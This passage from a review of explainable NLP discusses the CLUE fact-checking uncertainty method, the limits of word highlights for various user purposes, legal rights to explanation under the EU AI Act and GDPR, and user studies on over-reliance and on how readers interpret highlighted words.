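Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed CLUE to explain a model's uncertainty about a claim. The final version of the paper appeared in July 2026. CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the three possible verdicts, Supports, Refutes and Neutral:

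u = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the probability of verdict y. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39. With 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 it rises to 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then uses attention weights to find important phrase pairs between the claim and each piece of evidence, and between the pieces of evidence. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three highest-scoring pairs go into the prompt, which instructs the first model to give its verdict and explain how these pairs affect its confidence. For the vitamin example, the explanation might be that confidence is low because one trial found fewer colds and the other found no difference.

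A second version also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 selected attention heads, this version multiplies the attention on all words outside the chosen pairs by 0.01 and rescales the result. If the chosen words had 30% of a head's attention, this raises their share to about 98%. The steering is already active when the model states its verdict, so it could change the verdict as well as the explanation.

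The faithfulness test again inserted random words. An explanation should mention the inserted word more often when the word changes the model's uncertainty a lot. Across three models and two datasets, the correlation between mentions and the size of this change was between −0.130 and −0.028 with a simple prompt for conflicts that contained no phrase pairs. It was between 0.005 and 0.089 with the pairs in the prompt, and between 0.020 and 0.102 with steering. CLUE improved on the simple prompt in every case, but even a correlation of 0.102 is very weak and accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

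The written explanations also included at most 44% of the pairs supplied, and in that experiment 53% of the pairs they included had not been supplied. A reader therefore cannot tell which parts of the text come from the attribution scores. An interface could solve this by showing the original pairs next to the explanation. It should also label the disagreements between phrases as identified by a different model, because the fact-checking model may not have treated them as conflicts.

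Twelve people ranked explanations of 40 claims, comparing three at a time, from the two versions of CLUE and the simple prompt. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness about 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time, compared with 28% and 33% for the simple prompt. The CLUE figures appear to combine both versions. If so, random ranking would give CLUE about 67%, so its advantage in helpfulness would be small and its result for overall quality would be no better than chance. Sun and colleagues do report that each version separately ranked above the simple prompt.

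### What a highlight lacks for each purpose

To check whether an answer is true, a user can start from a highlight or link, but neither shows whether the source is reliable or whether other documents contradict it. Sun and colleagues cite interviews in which professional fact-checkers asked for systems to "show the work" behind a decision. When checking an answer, conflicting evidence that the model did not use can matter more than the words it used, and an accurate highlight would not mark that evidence.

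A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what would have changed it. In the running example, leave-one-out highlights both "not" and "fascinating" as evidence against Positive, but only deleting "not" would change the prediction to Positive. The highlighting does not show this difference, and it cannot show how adding missing information would affect the prediction.

An end user also needs to know whether the model's reason was legitimate. If a model rejects a job application and "career break" is highlighted, the applicant can't tell whether the model inferred a lack of recent experience or had learned to reject parents. The grounds for an appeal would be different in each case.

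Finding a systematic flaw in a model takes more than one case. The legal-advice heatmap from Rauba and colleagues gives good reason to suspect that names affect the model's answers, but it is not evidence that people with certain names get worse advice. End users can rarely test this on many prompts, because they see only their own results. A highlight is more useful here to a developer or auditor, who can investigate further.

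Someone learning a task from a model needs a rule that applies to new cases. A highlight on "not fascinating" marks a negation but doesn't show that "not" reverses the meaning of the next word. An example from the training data may teach more. The 2021 review describes a system that classified "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" as a question about a location, and explained that it resembled "What is the capital of California?", which has the same type of answer. A learner could work out the pattern from the two questions.

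Learning also differs from the other purposes because a faithful explanation can do harm. A student who saw faithful highlights from the classifier that recognised atheism by the word "Posting" would learn a false rule. For teaching, the explanation has to be correct about the subject, whether or not the model used the same reasoning.

### The legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems, for example in recruitment or credit scoring. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

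The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The reported new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed by area of use, which are the ones Article 86 concerns. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the general date appears to apply to it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and it is uncertain whether anyone can enforce it before December 2027.

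The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a related right when a decision is made entirely by automated means. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides what the person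 may see.

A list of highlighted words would probably not be enough on its own to satisfy Article 86 or the judgment, neither of which mentions highlighted words. It leaves out the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether a person reviewed its output, and it does not explain how the model used the words. The phrase "actually applied" also implies that the explanation has to be faithful, so a list that merely looks sensible would not be enough.

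A list of word scores could still be the first step towards an adequate explanation. If "career break" has a high score, the employer can run the model again on the same application without the break. The employer could then tell the applicant, for example, that the application would have reached the interview stage without the two-year gap, and that a recruiter saw the model's score before rejecting the application.

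## Do highlighted words help the people who read them?

Researchers test whether highlights help people by giving participants a task and comparing those who see highlights with those who don't. The results depend heavily on the task, because someone who has learned which words a model relies on may still be unable to tell when its answer is wrong.

### Predicting what the model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output for a new text. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants to predict a classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations. LIME improved their predictions for tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it did for film reviews. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not show which ones had helped them.

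*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora and colleagues, 2021) gave participants a more active task. They read a hotel review and guessed whether a classifier had labeled it genuine or fake. They then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, which updated on screen as they typed. In one example, the highlights suggested that the classifier associated "My" and "family" with fake reviews. The highlights appeared only during training, so the later test measured what participants had learned from them.

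Participants who had seen the weight of each word during training lowered a simple linear model's confidence further than those who had not, but the usual highlights gave no such advantage with a BERT classifier. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so people can learn it once and reuse it, whereas a local highlight for BERT explains only one prediction. Participants could manipulate BERT when the highlights came from a linear model trained to imitate it, which suggests that they needed general rules about words.

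Written explanations are not clearly better for this purpose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 participants a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. One such pair is whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

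| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prediction (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions, all follow-up questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Follow-up adds facts to the question | 76% | 82% |
| Follow-up changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Each condition's accuracy figure comes from about 700 predictions, so its standard error is nearly two percentage points, and the overall gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Participants saw the explanations on their second attempt, so some of the extra confidence may have come from answering again.

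Participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation from GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the comparison did not determine its answer. Hong and Roth found that such details sometimes led people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

They also gave the task to other language models, which gained far more from the explanations. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one about 15. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess. Even so, testing explanations on a model in place of a human reader, as in the earlier comparison of single tokens and span pairs, may greatly overstate how much they help people.

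### Why better accuracy can be misleading

Many highlights are meant to help people make decisions with a model's advice. Lai and Tan tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had written the deceptive ones. Some participants saw a heatmap of the words that influenced a linear classifier's predictions, some saw similar reviews from the training data, and some saw a heatmap that marked words at random.

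In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative. They compared several kinds of highlight with showing only the model's confidence. One kind explained the most likely label, another explained both labels, and a third switched between these two kinds. In another condition, an expert chose the highlighted words.

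*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data from both experiments. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
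| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Any of the four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Any of the four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The random heatmap improved accuracy by 7 points, even though it contains no information about the review. This is most likely because coloured words made the classifier's prediction look better supported, so people followed it more often. Untrained people are poor at spotting fake reviews, so following a more accurate classifier raises their accuracy. The real heatmap improved accuracy by only about 3 points more than the random one, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

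People who follow a model more often also accept its output more often when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong output **over-reliance**. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and highlights lead people to accept both right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often.

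| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 35% | 45% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 73% | 79% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 70% | 70% |

With the better model, people's accuracy rises by 6 points, although they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They would be even more accurate, at 80%, if they accepted every prediction. With the weaker model, the gain disappears. A study therefore needs to report separately how often people accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

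### Over-reliance in later studies

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while making decisions. Feature-based explanations did not improve their decisions over having no AI support, and led them to accept wrong predictions. Example-based explanations reduced over-reliance, and people who saw them did better than either people or the AI alone. Readers can compare an example with the case at hand, but a highlighted word gives them little to check the prediction against.

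Highlights can help people check answers faster without making their checks more reliable. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marks the facts in a question that support its reasoning. The model generates these marks as text, just as a chatbot might list the words it used, so they are not attribution scores. Participants checked the model's answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, some with the marks and some with the marks removed.

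Participants took 47 seconds on average to make a decision with highlights, about 15 seconds less than without them. They recognised 84.5% of the model's right answers but only 54.8% of its wrong ones. The highlights tended to make people believe that a wrong answer was correct, and the time saved does not make up for this if the purpose of the check is to find errors.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants evaluated tutors' responses with the help of an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Explanations helped modestly, especially when participants saw both written reasoning and highlights. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. The written reasoning influenced participants more than the highlights did, whether the AI was right or wrong.

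Novices in that study followed the AI more readily. This raised their overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. People who know less about a subject have more to gain from a good model and are less able to notice when it fails. Participants spent more time on tasks with AI help, unlike those in the *HoT* study. The two studies made different comparisons, because everyone in the *HoT* study was already checking an AI's answer.

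*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2024) uses a task closer to professional work, checking legal claims against a contract. The AI's predictions, with or without explanations, did not help people work faster while maintaining their accuracy. Guo and colleagues also cite a large meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations. It covers many kinds of explanation and data, so it provides little evidence about word highlights in particular.

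### How people read the colours

Highlighting may fail to help because readers misjudge what it shows. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation over Text*, asked people how important each word in a coloured text had been to the model. The colours already showed this importance, but irrelevant features such as word length still changed people's judgements.

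Heatmaps give longer words more coloured space. If "not" and "fascinating" have the same score, they get the same colour, but "fascinating" has 11 letters and "not" has three, so it fills nearly four times as much space. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts, and colours adjusted for the expected misreading, could reduce some of the distortion. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a later paper involving some of the same researchers, found that the words next to a highlighted word also affect how readers interpret it. Readers can therefore get the wrong impression of which words the model used even when the attribution scores are accurate.

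### Inventing reasons for a highlighted word

Even a reader who judges the scores correctly has to work out why a word mattered, which is difficult for some words. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied sentiment classifiers that treat the word "problems" in a product review as a sign of praise. The association is sensible because the word often occurs in phrases such as "no problems", but a highlight on "problems" alone looks like a mistake. They found in an online study with 300 participants that their methods could detect such words and explain them effectively.

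Nearby words don't always explain why a highlighted word affects the prediction. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) uses a classifier that took "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review was fake. All the hotels were in Chicago, so a reader has no obvious reason to find the word suspicious.

Qu, Guo and Wang observed eight participants in detail. Each participant judged four genuine and four deceptive reviews, and saw the classifier's prediction for each. The researchers warned them that the classifier could make mistakes. In one phase, the important words were highlighted. In the other, each highlighted word also came with a written pattern, such as that deceptive reviews tend to name places and brands. The researchers then interviewed the participants.

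All eight participants were confused when they saw only the highlights. Their explanations for the highlights were often speculative and differed from person to person. One participant "couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". When people could not find a reason, they either ignored the highlights or made up an explanation that had no basis in how the classifier worked.

This kind of error is hard to detect from the highlight itself. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, so its weights do show which words affected the prediction. A person could correctly see from the highlight that "Chicago" affected the prediction and still be wrong about why. Asking people only whether they understood the explanation might not reveal this.

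When shown the written patterns, all eight participants began to reason about the style of a review rather than individual words. Seven accepted the patterns that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. Eight people are too few to estimate how common these reactions are. Qu, Guo and Wang also summarise a separate online study with 220 participants. People who had seen the patterns were significantly better at later detecting deceptive reviews without help than people who had seen only the important words.

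### Is the supplied reason correct?

Language models generated the written patterns by suggesting explanations for the classifier's 30 most reliable words. For "Chicago", the suggested explanation was that writers of fake reviews like to use a hotel's full name, including the city.

Qu, Guo and Wang tested the suggestions by giving them to the same language models as advice for spotting fake reviews. This increased the accuracy of four models by 2 to 5 percentage points. They also tried patterns from other sources with one of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5.

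| Advice given to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Patterns based on the classifier's important words | 69.6% |
| Patterns based on 60 sample reviews | 62.7% |
| Patterns based on the model's general knowledge | 59.9% |

Advice based on general knowledge made the model worse, although it may have sounded just as convincing. The important words were therefore useful clues to real patterns in the data. The pattern behind "Chicago" seems to hold elsewhere, because city names were also among the strongest signs of fake reviews in a second dataset from Houston, New York and Los Angeles.

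But a pattern that is true of fake reviews may not explain the classifier's predictions. The classifier only learned that "Chicago" was more common in the fake reviews it trained on. It has no representation of branding, and it would give the word the same weight in a review that never names the hotel. The explanation about hotel names can help people spot fake reviews, but it would mislead anyone who used it to understand the classifier.

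### Why people prefer written explanations

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared highlights produced by layer-wise relevance propagation with written explanations of fake-review verdicts. In the study, 166 participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
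|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +1.33 |
| Understandability | +1.31 |
| Trust | +1.22 |
| Support for the decision | +1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | +1.04 |
| Less mental effort | +0.83 |

Participants clearly preferred written explanations, and one example suggests why. One review described a toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and later as a birthday present for a son. The written explanation pointed out this contradiction, which a reader can check at once. The heatmap coloured individual words, so the reader had to find the connection between them. One participant asked for a short note beside the highlights to explain their relevance, and several wanted short texts combined with a few highlights.

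The six ratings overlap too much to count as six independent results. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and most of the others were nearly as closely related, so participants probably formed one general opinion and expressed it on every scale. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not measure whether people made better decisions.

The written explanations may not have explained the classifier. Naveed and colleagues instructed a language model to classify the review itself and to give reasons that matched how people judge reviews. They also told it to make the explanation convincing and trustworthy. The high trust ratings are therefore no evidence of faithfulness, which the study did not test.

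Matching an explanation to people's beliefs is also risky because the beliefs may be wrong. Naveed and colleagues based their explanations on interviews with ten people, who tended to trust short, simple reviews and suspect long, detailed ones. In the hotel data, however, the patterns for genuine reviews included specific room features and local landmarks. The two studies used different kinds of review, so both could be right about their own data. But one interviewee admitted having believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then finding that this was not always true.

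### Checking the evidence

In fact-checking, a person can read the source documents instead of judging the model by its explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how 208 participants used both the documents and the explanations. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and certainty. They could open two evidence documents for each claim and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

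Warren and colleagues divided the participants into three groups, none of which saw highlighted words. One group read explanations of the model's uncertainty, produced with the CLUE method described earlier, which links agreeing and conflicting phrases. Another read explanations of the verdict. The control group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and its certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
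|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Based decisions on the evidence, by their own account | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Usefulness rating when the verdict was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.76 | 4.24 |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict. Participants in every group were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The difference between the first two rows is 39 points for uncertainty explanations and 37 for both verdict explanations and no explanation. People still found the written explanations helpful and rated them above the middle of the scale, even when the verdict was wrong.

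Warren and colleagues see the lack of extra over-reliance as encouraging, and suggest that explanations tied closely to evidence may help people notice errors. This is plausible because some participants reported spotting mistakes in the model's logic. But the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed an increase of a few points. The verdict group did accept wrong verdicts 4 points more often than the control group.

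The effect on reading is clearer, as participants with an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. This can save effort, but it can also make readers miss evidence that the explanation leaves out.

Participants said they used the evidence more than any other source, and only three of the 208 never opened any of it. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants probably looked more often here because the documents were on the same screen, although the fact-checking task may also have encouraged them. A designer who wants users to check an answer should therefore show the relevant passage beside it.

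The study does not show how much the evidence improved decisions, because it had no group without documents. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so participants could not know where the statistics came from, but some still treated them as a sign of reliability.

### Are the tasks or the highlights to blame?

Supporters can reply that highlights had little chance to help in many of these tasks. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive by reading it, so a highlight cannot improve their answer. On this view, the poor results show only that the researchers chose unsuitable tasks.

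Results from Guo and colleagues support this reply. They calculated how much information the explanations added to the decisions people made without them. For the sentiment tasks, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing, so a small pilot study could have predicted the disappointing result. For the hotel reviews, by contrast, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing, which left plenty of room for help.

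They also proved that a perfectly rational reader would gain nothing from a highlight in any such task. A highlight is calculated from the text and the prediction, so it adds no information about the correct answer to what they already contain. It can help only people who fail to use everything in the text, as real readers do. The proof covers only decisions about the correct answer. A highlight could still teach people something about the model, which is what a developer looking for a shortcut wants.

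The reply about easy tasks explains the sentiment results well, but it does not explain the hotel-review result, where the task was hard and accuracy rose, but random highlights produced most of the gain. It also does not explain the contract study, where people had a demanding document to check. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues agree that suitable tasks are rare, and found that only a few of the many datasets used in research on explanations met their criteria.

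Another reply is that the highlights were inaccurate. If a method marks words that the model did not use, its failure to help readers doesn't show that accurate highlights would also fail. The results with hotel reviews offer some support, since people learned to manipulate a linear model from its true weights but learned nothing useful from standard highlights for BERT. *HoT* also cites a 2019 experiment in which good highlights reduced the time and effort needed to classify texts, while poor ones lowered accuracy.

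However, accurate highlights are not enough to help readers. The participants who were confused by "Chicago" saw words from a linear classifier whose weights are known exactly, so a more faithful method would have highlighted the same word and left them just as confused. Better attribution methods can correct a highlight that marks the wrong words, but they cannot explain why a word matters or stop people from trusting a prediction because it comes with coloured text.

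A stronger experiment would plant a shortcut in the training data, as Bastings and colleagues did, so researchers know which words the model uses. Some participants would see those words highlighted, some would see plausible but wrong words highlighted, and others would see random highlights or none. If accurate highlights help, the first group should reject more of the wrong predictions caused by the shortcut while still accepting the right ones.
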